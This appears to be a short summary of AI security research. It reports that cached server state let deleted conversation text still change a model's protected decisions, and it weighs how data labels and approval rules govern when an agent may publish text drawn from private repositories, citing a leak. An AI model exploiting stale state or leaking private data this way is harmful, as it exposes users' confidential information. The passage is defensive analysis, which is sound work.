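Deleting text from a conversation may not remove its influence, because the server that runs the model can keep the results of earlier computation to save time. In 25 of 63 audited cases, this stored state changed a protected decision after the platform had abandoned a line of work and removed its text from the request. Rebuilding the state fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep state for a whole session.

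Even complete labels can't determine when private information should become public. Someone who writes release notes from a private repository intends to publish part of what they read there. GitHub's blanket opt-out would permit this, but it would also permit Noma's leak. A safer exception would cover one finished text and one destination, and require approval from someone with authority over the private data. That person would still have to read the text, because its label records only that it came from a private source, not whether it is sensitive.
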